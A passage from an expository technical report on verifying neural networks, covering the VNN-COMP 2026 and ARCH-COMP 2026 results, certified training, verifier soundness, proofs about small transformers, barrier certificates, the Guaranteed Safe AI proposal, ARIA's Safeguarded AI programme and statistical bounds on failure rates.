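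The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs the calculations on graphics processors. The β in its name refers to its method of including the conditions from each split, such as $a \le 0$, in the bound. Verifiers of this type commonly begin with a quick search for a counterexample, because finding one disproves the property.

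The competition provides a rough measure of how much branching helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because several image benchmarks exclude properties that basic CROWN can prove.

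### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks in its regular track and 6 in its extended track, with 3,618 instances in total. Each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the previous year's contest had 25 benchmarks.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, followed by vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726.

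NeuralSAT scored zero on the safeNLP sentence benchmark despite giving 963 correct answers, because the penalty for its 86 wrong answers outweighed them.

The table shows how many instances each of the top three verifiers solved in the regular track. The last column covers every entrant except Agate, an unfinished verifier with 955 wrong answers. Its developer blames these partly on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

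| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft adviser (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | ACT 3, nnenum 1 |
| Safe sets for controllers (cersyve) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | nnenum 1 |
| Remaining component life (Collins) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Slanted digits (distribution shift) | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | ACT 7 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
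| Quadrotor stability (LSNC) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Malware detection (MalBeWare) | 150 | 150 | 148 | 146 | nnenum 2 |
| Databases and video streaming (NN4Sys) | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 120 | 120 | 94 | 0 |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | NeuralSAT 86, nnenum 54 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | SuperSimple 14, CORA 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
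| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Moving camera (MetaRoom) | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 0 |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 59 | 53 | 21 | NeuralSAT 8, α,β-CROWN 1 |
| Generated vehicle images (cGAN) | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | SobolBox 2 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 0 |
| CORA image classifiers | 180 | 152 | 152 | 150 | 0 |
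| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 0 |

In the extended track, α,β-CROWN answered all 245 instances, vibecheck 232 and PyRAT 184, and nobody received a penalty.

Solving an instance often means showing that the network violates the property. Of the 1,080 safeNLP properties, 662 were false. Verifiers found a counterexample to robustness in every traffic-sign instance they solved. In the extended track, all 50 monotonicity properties of the aircraft adviser's networks were false.

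### What scale means for a verifier

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for the vision transformers in the ViT benchmark, which have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

The number of units that could be either on or off within the region is a better guide to difficulty. If the small network's inputs are restricted to $0.5 \le x_1 \le 1$ and $-0.5 \le x_2 \le 0.5$, then $a$ and $b$ are never negative, so both units are always on, $y = 2x_1$ throughout, and no splitting is necessary. Some VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most units in a fixed state. The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but more units can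 switch, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, add another difficulty. Their attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input and pass the results through an exponential function, so the verifier has to enclose curved surfaces as well as the single bend of a ReLU. To make verification feasible, the ViT benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers and replaces the standard layer normalisation with a simpler component. Each image value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

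### Certified training and its cost

Engineers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. Ordinary training improves the answer on each example. Certified training computes bounds on the outputs for every input near the example and penalises the network if a wrong class could win anywhere within those bounds. With interval bounds alone this penalty is severe, because the bounds include outputs that the network can never produce. MTL-IBP, the method behind the competition's certified-training benchmark, therefore mixes it with the loss on the worst input that an attack can find:

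$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly training favours tight interval bounds.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* mentions results that extend the universal approximation theorem, which concerns what networks can represent, to verification with interval bounds. In principle, a network that approximates a given function can also have nearly exact interval bounds, but the known construction is probably exponential in the size of the domain.

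Networks trained for certification are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network trained for changes of up to 2/255 correctly classified 83.5% of the test images, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%, meaning that the answer was correct and no permitted change could alter it. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

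Verification itself also takes computing time. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Timeouts were much more common for the networks trained for 2/255 than for those trained for 8/255, so the more accurate networks were also harder to verify.

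The timeouts make it impossible to tell whether the standard network or a wider one is more robust. For changes of up to 2/255, the standard network's true certified accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on how many of its timeouts are provable. The wider network had more than twice as many timeouts, and its range is 60.3% to 74.6%.

### Can the verifier be trusted?

Verification software has bugs like any other software. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to refute, because somebody has to find one.

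The ViT benchmark excludes nearly every instance for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a verifier that called every property true would probably never be caught. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances and received the benchmark's top score. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it proved 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it made ten errors on other benchmarks. Its ViT results may be correct, but the benchmark provides no evidence of whether they are.

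The scoring also rewards correct guesses. SobolBox samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if the resulting outputs stay well within the limit. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but the official count credits it with 204 of them. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. That threshold is lower if errors can go undetected.

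Two benchmarks test whether verifiers give wrong answers. SAT ReLU uses logical formulas generated with known answers. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. SuperSimple's attack found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, received one. The published counts don't separate false proofs from counterexamples that fail when rerun, so some of these penalties may be for failed counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs.

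#### Rounding

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although deployed networks round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $16{,}777{,}216 + 1$ gives $16{,}777{,}216$. Subtracting $16{,}777{,}216$ from that result gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. The order in which a program adds the same numbers can therefore change whether a network satisfies a property.

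A verifier's own calculations have the same weakness unless it rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In 2026, PyRAT's developers limited their claim of floating-point soundness to calculations on ordinary processors, which excludes the graphics processors that PyRAT also uses for larger networks.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that were slightly outside the permitted region. A property can hold throughout a region and fail just outside it, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in one fixed software version. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid, and any verifier that claimed a proof is penalised. If the output violates the property only with a tolerance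 of $10^{-4}$, the counterexample still earns full points, but verifiers that claimed a proof are not penalised.

Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, as happened in the extended track's cruise-control benchmark. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one property must have been both "proved" and "refuted", yet no tool received a penalty, probably because of the allowance.

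#### Certificates

A better solution would be for verifiers to produce proofs, called certificates, that a small independent program can check. For the small network, the certificate would list the three cases and the inequalities that give $y \le 2$ in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, so no one would have to trust the program that found the cases. Certificates can be very long, because a large search may end in a vast number of cases. The competition does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe making them compulsory as a longer-term goal.

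Certificates would be especially useful for vibecheck, the runner-up in both tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The verifier combines most of the field's techniques and adds a solver for branch and bound that its developers think may be original. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh.

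The competition results are good but limited evidence that vibecheck is sound. It received no penalties for 3,340 answers across the two tracks and solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, half of which required a proof. That is a better record than those of several verifiers that researchers have developed for years. But testing can miss a rare bug that produces a false proof on a network outside the competition. A certificate would let others check each proof without having to trust the verifier, regardless of who or what wrote it.

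### How far the methods reach with language models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied bound propagation to GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They tested whether the model's choice of next token stays the same when every number in the input's embedding changes by up to 0.002. They certified that the choice was stable for 45 of 50 inputs when they compared it with the 20 most likely alternatives, but for only 20 inputs when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

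These certificates cover only very small changes to short inputs. By the researchers' calibration, a change of 0.002 is about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region contains no other sentence. The stated dimensions of the attention tests imply inputs of only eight tokens. An attack found no violation of the whole-model results in 450 trials, but those results are not strictly proofs, because they use an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety.

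Their results for the first layer have a firmer basis and show what verification can add to interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Earlier research had identified two of GPT-2 small's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, as detectors of repeated words. In the new tests, one head kept its focus on the same token under every change of up to 0.0005 for all 60 prompts, while the other did so for only one prompt.

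Another approach is to rebuild the model so that a solver can handle it. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) started with a GPT-2-sized model that used simpler attention and activation functions, then removed its normalisation layers and replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs. The model's task was to close a quotation with a single or double mark to match the opening one. Somani isolated a three-connection circuit and verified that it gives the right answer on 1,280 fixed prompts, ignores irrelevant changes, needs each connection, and tolerates small changes to its final internal values.

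The last of these properties has a particularly simple proof. Without normalisation, each candidate's score is a linear function of the final internal values. If the correct mark leads by a margin $m$ and the two candidates have weight vectors $u$ and $v$, no change of up to $\epsilon$ in each value can reverse the decision as long as

$$m > \epsilon\,\lVert u - v \rVert_1,$$

where the right-hand side adds up the absolute differences between the weights. The complete set of checks took 67 seconds.

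Somani states that the theorem covers only the rebuilt circuit, not the original model, and only those 1,280 prompts. A solver found a counterexample outside those prompts. For a very similar task, choosing between closing brackets, exact reproduction required all 144 attention heads. In earlier experiments with a much smaller model, retraining after the replacement restored the right answers but let the model bypass the new program, so the program did not explain how the model produced them. Somani later prevented this by freezing every parameter outside the programs.

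In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove facts about a model's accuracy over all its inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A brute-force proof runs a model on all 16.8 million sequences and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models, but the computation required grows exponentially with sequence length.

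Interpretability work showed that these models attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the next smaller one, and then copy the number they attend to. A proof can use this structure as a shortcut, examining only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and assuming the worst about everything else. This proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force and still guarantees an accuracy of 95% on average. A further shortcut cuts the computation by another factor of 16, but the guarantee drops to 70%.

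*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model, because a more faithful explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. The proofs also show how much an explanation leaves out, since they must assume the worst case for every unexplained part of the network. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases accumulate across components until the bound becomes useless, even when the actual errors are small. Their models had one layer with one attention head, while GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

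## Proving safety relative to a model of the environment

Bak and Tran found collisions despite proofs about individual advisories, because each advisory changes the network's next input. To prove that the whole control loop is safe, an engineer has to describe the physical system under control, called the plant, in equations, and the proof then applies to those equations.

A typical example is the cruise controller in the annual ARCH competition, which tests tools for verifying neural networks that control physical systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the task. A small network reads the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and sets the acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the distance in metres must stay at or above

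$$D_{\text{safe}} = 10 + 1.4\,v,$$

where $v$ is the car's own speed in metres per second. At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 metres and the required gap is about 52. A simulation follows one starting point through 50 decisions by the network, but a proof has to cover every starting point.

### Reachable sets

The usual method follows a whole set of states instead of a single one. Let $R_0$ contain every permitted starting state. In each control period $k$, the tool does the following:

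1. It computes a range that contains every output the network can give for the states in $R_k$, using bounds like those for a network on its own.
2. It computes a set that contains every state the plant can pass through during the period under those outputs.
3. It checks that this set contains no unsafe state.
4. It takes an enclosure of the states at the end of the period as $R_{k+1}$ and repeats.

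If every check succeeds, the system is safe up to the time limit. If one fails, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure may include states that the system never reaches.

These extra states tend to multiply. Suppose that $x$ starts anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, the controller outputs $u = -x/2$, and the next state is $x + u$, so $x$ halves at every step. A tool that stores only ranges records that $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$ and $u$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, but not that $u$ is always $-x/2$. It therefore computes that the next state is between $-1.5$ and $1.5$. After ten steps, the true state is within 0.001 of zero, but the computed range extends from $-57.7$ to $57.7$.

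The shape of the enclosure causes a similar problem. If a square of states turns by 45 degrees and the tool encloses it in an upright box, the box is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. After eight such turns, the states have returned to where they started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

Better tools track how the quantities depend on each other. CROWN-Reach extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN. It combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, curved shapes that record these dependencies.

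Tools can also split the starting set into pieces. A hundred pieces would reduce the final error in the example above from 57.7 to about 0.58, but would take a hundred times as much computation. The number of pieces multiplies when there are several state variables. CROWN-Reach split the starting set of a quadrotor into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to prove that the aircraft settles at the right altitude.

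### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A reachable set usually covers a fixed period. A barrier certificate can prove safety for all time without following any runs. Write $\dot x = f(x)$ for the plant and controller together, $X_0$ for the starting states and $X_u$ for the unsafe ones. A barrier certificate is a smooth function $B$ that satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for } x \in X_0,\\
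B(x) &> 0 && \text{for } x \in X_u,\\
\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x) &< 0 && \text{wherever } B(x) = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The expression $\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x)$ is the rate at which $B$ changes along a run. A run would have to cross from $B \le 0$ to $B > 0$ to become unsafe, but it can't, because $B$ is falling at every point where $B = 0$.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that a system settles at a target state, here $x = 0$:

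$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) < 0 \;\text{ for } x \ne 0.$$

A Lyapunov function $V$ works like energy that drains away until the system comes to rest. If the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a bounded region $V(x) \le c$, every run that starts there approaches the target. Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions are the continuous counterparts of, respectively, the invariant and the shrinking quantity in proofs about programs.

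Consider a cart on a rail. Let $x_1$ be its distance from the middle in metres and $x_2$ its speed in metres per second. The controller sets the acceleration to $-x_1 - x_2$, so

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 - x_2.$$

The cart starts within 1 metre of the middle at no more than 1 metre per second, and the rail ends 2 metres from the middle on each side. Take

$$V = 3x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2 = 2x_1^2 + (x_1+x_2)^2 + x_2^2.$$

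The second form shows that $V$ is positive except at zero. Its rate of change is

$$(6x_1 + 2x_2)\,x_2 + (2x_1 + 4x_2)(-x_1 - x_2) = -2(x_1^2 + x_2^2),$$

which is negative except at zero. So $V$ is a Lyapunov function, and the cart settles in the middle.

The same function provides a barrier. $V$ is at most $3 + 2 + 2 = 7$ at the start and at least 10 at either end of the rail. The function $B = V - 8$ is therefore negative on every starting state and positive on every unsafe one. Because $B$ also decreases wherever it equals zero, the cart never reaches either end of the rail.

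Suppose a neural network replaces the formula, and its output differs from $-x_1 - x_2$ by at most 0.6. The error adds at most $0.6\,|2x_1 + 4x_2|$ to the rate of change of $V$. On the border $V = 8$, this is always less than $2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, so the barrier still works. The Lyapunov argument no longer works, because a constant error of 0.6 would leave the cart at rest 0.6 metres from the middle. If a network verifier proves the 0.6 limit, the barrier argument shows that a cart starting inside the border stays inside it.

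For larger systems, nobody can find $B$ or $V$ by hand, so researchers train a second network as the certificate. A verifier checks the inequalities, and any counterexample becomes training data for the next attempt.

When the plant behaves randomly, a certificate can bound the probability of harm instead. It needs a function $B \ge 0$ that is at least 1 on every unsafe state and does not increase on average:

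$$\mathbb{E}\,[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \le B(x_k) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{the run ever becomes unsafe}) \le B(x_0).$$

Suppose that at each step, a robot near the edge of a platform moves one centimetre towards the edge with probability 1/3 and one centimetre away with probability 2/3. If $d$ is its distance from the edge in centimetres, then $B = 2^{-d}$ stays the same on average. If the robot starts ten centimetres from the edge, the chance that it ever falls is therefore at most $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand.

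### The 2026 competition for controllers

CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in the ARCH category for neural-network controllers in 2026. The organisers deliberately publish no ranking. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe gap for 5 seconds | All four tools proved it |
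| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA) | Stay within limits for 20 seconds, or reach a target within 5 | Three tools proved the limits and all four proved the target |
| Unicycle model of a car | Reach a target within 10 seconds | Three tools proved it |
| Vertical collision avoidance (VerticalCAS) | Stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for 10 steps | True for some descent rates, false for others |
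| Single pendulum | Keep the angle in range from 0.5 to 1 second | Three tools proved it; immrax refuted a different version |
| Double pendulum | Stay within limits, with a separate limit for each of two controllers | Two tools proved one case and three refuted the other |
| Airplane | Limit sideways movement and rotation for 2 seconds | Three tools refuted it |
| Attitude control | Avoid an unsafe set for 3 seconds | Three tools proved it; immrax's published results conflict |
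| Quadrotor | Settle at a set altitude within 5 seconds | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool proved it |
| Robot navigation | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, with two controllers | All four tools proved one controller; CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both |
| Pole balanced on a cart (CartPole) | Keep position and angle within 0.001 from 8 to 10 seconds | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

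The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. But even a small controller can be hard to verify if it acts often. The CartPole network runs every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 decisions and then show that the pole is almost perfectly still. CORA proved this only with each starting range shrunk to 40% of its original width.

The docking problem has only 40 decisions and simple equations of motion. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its unusual speed limit, which contains square roots:

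$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}.$$

The starting set also leaves very little room for error. The fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396, and the speed limit at the closest permitted starting distance is 0.403. An over-approximation of less than 2% is enough to make the computed set touch the unsafe region. CORA's computed set grew out of control even though its simulations looked stable. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the maximum starting speed in each direction.

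The training method can make a controller much easier to verify. In the navigation benchmark, one network was trained in the ordinary way on single states, and a second was trained on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

VerticalCAS, which is related to the report's aircraft adviser, tells pilots to climb or descend. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only two fixed strategies: always choosing the middle acceleration, or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. When the aircraft was initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the requirement was met under the first strategy but violated under the second. A violation is less serious than it sounds, because the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds at that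 point before they lose horizontal separation.

### Falsification

When a proof fails, the property may still be true, so tools also search for a run that violates it, which is called falsification. This can be much faster than a proof because one violating run is enough. JuliaReach started the airplane from the highest permitted value of every variable and found a violation within seven control periods. For the double pendulum, JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to refute one controller's property and almost 14 minutes to prove the other's.

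A search for a violation can try random starting points, the corners of the starting set, or points close to the worst run so far, as measured by a score such as the one from signal temporal logic. Ordinary simulation rounds its results, so CORA and JuliaReach recompute a violating run with sets that enclose the numerical error. This proves that the violation follows from the model's equations and is not just a rounding error.

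Simulations suggest that the docking controller is safe, but there is neither a proof of safety nor a counterexample. An engineer could shrink the set of starting states, use a more precise method or retrain the controller.

Verification tools reached different verdicts on the same network and single pendulum because they modelled the controller's timing differently. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds and proved the requirement. immrax can't represent this delay, so it modelled a controller that updates continuously, and a simulation missed the required range. Each verdict is correct for its own model, but a buyer would need to know which model matched the product.

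### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this pattern from controllers to AI systems in general. Seshia and Wing, whose accounts of the difficulties of verified AI appeared earlier, are among the co-authors. The proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
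- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the cart example, these are the equations of motion, the ends of the rail and the check on $B$. For a more general system, the result would often be a probability bound,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{W}(\text{the system violates } S) \le \varepsilon,$$

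where $W$ is the world model and $S$ the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verification on separate scales, which makes the proposal less absolute than its name suggests. World models range from no explicit model, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect and causal models that human experts have audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The top grade is a guarantee for every possible world, which needs no particular model. Specifications range from none at all to a complete account of everything people want. Verification ranges from no quantitative guarantee, through testing, to formal proof. The three grades can differ, so a formal proof may depend on a poor world model.

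Tegmark and Omohundro go further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), claiming that such systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible, so a proof can constrain even an AI that is more capable than its makers. People needn't understand how an AI found a proof, because a small, trusted program can check it. If a neural network is too complicated to verify, another AI could extract what it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Hardware could then block code that lacks the required proof. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and chips that work only in permitted locations.

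The argument about checking has held up well. Anthropic's 180 million lines of machine-checked proofs show that people can use proofs far too long for anyone to read. There is much less evidence that an AI can rewrite a large network as verifiable code, since the successes so far involve very small models or single circuits. A proof also rules out an outcome only within its model of the world, which may leave out, for example, an attacker who reaches a synthesiser's circuits with a soldering iron.

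### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set out to build such a system. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes the original aim as showing that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

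The plan had three areas. Researchers would create languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area in late 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million went to the software tools. ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. One reason it gave was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be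 made openly available". Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. The team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the industry's processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects, some of which have closed, on subjects such as certificates for random systems and the verification of neural networks. Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions through assume-guarantee reasoning. ARIA has not announced a working gatekeeper or a finished guarantee for an AI system that controls something physical.

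In December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call, which closed in July. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann still includes controllers for physical systems among the later goals, but the programme has given up on using a gatekeeper demonstration to change how companies release powerful AI. It will first test whether AI can produce secure software that survives attack. Such software would be useful even if nobody builds a general world model.

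### The gap between model and world

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that nobody can model the physical world closely enough to prove that an AI system is safe. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, one might have to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes, but a human body has trillions of much more complicated cells.

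Proponents reply that the model in a safety proof can be inexact as long as it is conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real system might do and perhaps much that it won't. The cart's barrier tolerates any unknown acceleration of up to 0.6 metres per second squared, so a proof with an exact controller would still hold under friction or a draught within that limit, even if the model included neither. Proponents would also choose narrower properties to prove. A proof that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens requires a model of the machine, not of the human body.

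This reply works for machines with well-understood physics and limited surroundings, but less well where people or other living things determine the outcome. A conservative model of a reader would have to allow almost any reaction to a chatbot's message, so no message would be provably safe. The narrower question about DNA leaves out some dangers, because a synthesiser that rejects every listed pathogen may still make a new one. The objection therefore rules out proving that a general-purpose AI will cause no serious harm, even if people could agree on a definition of harm.

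Another objection is that a prediction needs accurate data about the present. Researchers who mapped about one-millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data. No one could measure a whole person, let alone a society, in enough detail to start a precise simulation.

Reachability methods partly address this, because they start from a set of possible states. If a sensor is accurate to within half a metre, the starting set can include every position within half a metre of the reading. But wide starting sets make proofs harder. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor property when six of its position and speed variables could each start anywhere between $-0.4$ and $0.4$. It succeeded when each range was a hundred times narrower, from $-0.004$ to $0.004$.

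The starting set must also contain the true state. For a system with a camera, this depends on a perception network. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want such components to report their uncertainty, and to output "unknown" outside the conditions in which they are reliable. That would stop a verifier from treating a doubtful detection as a fact, but it wouldn't help if the network confidently overlooked a pedestrian. The objection about initial conditions is thus manageable for a drone with good sensors, but remains serious for any system whose relevant state nobody can measure.

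The most general objection is that a proof holds only for the model, not necessarily for the real environment. Proponents accept this and propose to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. Ammann wants the programme's languages to represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a probability. A verifier can then prove a bound that holds for every model in a family.

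If the true chance of the robot on the platform moving towards the edge is 0.4 instead of 1/3, its chance of eventually falling from ten centimetres away is 1.7%, about 18 times the earlier bound. An engineer who knows only that the chance of moving towards the edge is at most 0.4 can use $B = (2/3)^d$, which proves the 1.7% bound for every value up to 0.4. This guarantee is weaker, but it relies on an assumption that is more likely to be true.

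Someone still has to justify the 0.4. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{harm and the model holds}) + \Pr(\text{the model fails}).$$

A verifier can bound only the first term on the right. If that bound is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the total bound is still about 1%. More proof can't lower it below that 1%, which has to be estimated from experiments, operating experience or expert judgement. Engineers accept estimates for bridges and aircraft too, but they have long records of how bridges and aircraft fail, which don't exist for a new kind of AI.

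Monitoring can reduce the harm from a bad model. Ammann proposes checking during operation whether observations still agree with the model of the environment. If the cart's acceleration falls outside the permitted error, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup. This works only if the monitor can detect the departure from the model in time to act. It could detect a strong gust of wind before a drone leaves its safe region, but detecting a dangerous DNA sample after it has left the laboratory would be too late.

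AI has already made formal methods much more powerful for software, which critics doubted would happen soon enough to matter. Models of software also match reality most closely, because engineers design processors to follow precise rules. According to Ammann, verified components such as the seL4 kernel, used in an earlier American military programme, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. AI can also make proofs about physical systems easier to produce, but learning how a new virus behaves in the human body still takes experiments.

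## Bounding failure rates by sampling

When a system is too large to verify by proof, engineers can run it thousands of times, count the failures and calculate a bound on the failure rate. This requires no access to the network's internals and no model of its environment.

### From a clean test to a bound

Let $p$ be the probability that a single run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

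$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$.

If a refund agent handles 3,000 independent test conversations without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. That bound still allows up to roughly 1,000 failures in a million conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 conversations are too few to show it. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, at the same confidence, takes about three million conversations without a failure.

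The 95% describes the test, not this particular agent. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a failure.

When $k$ runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, finds the $p$ that solves

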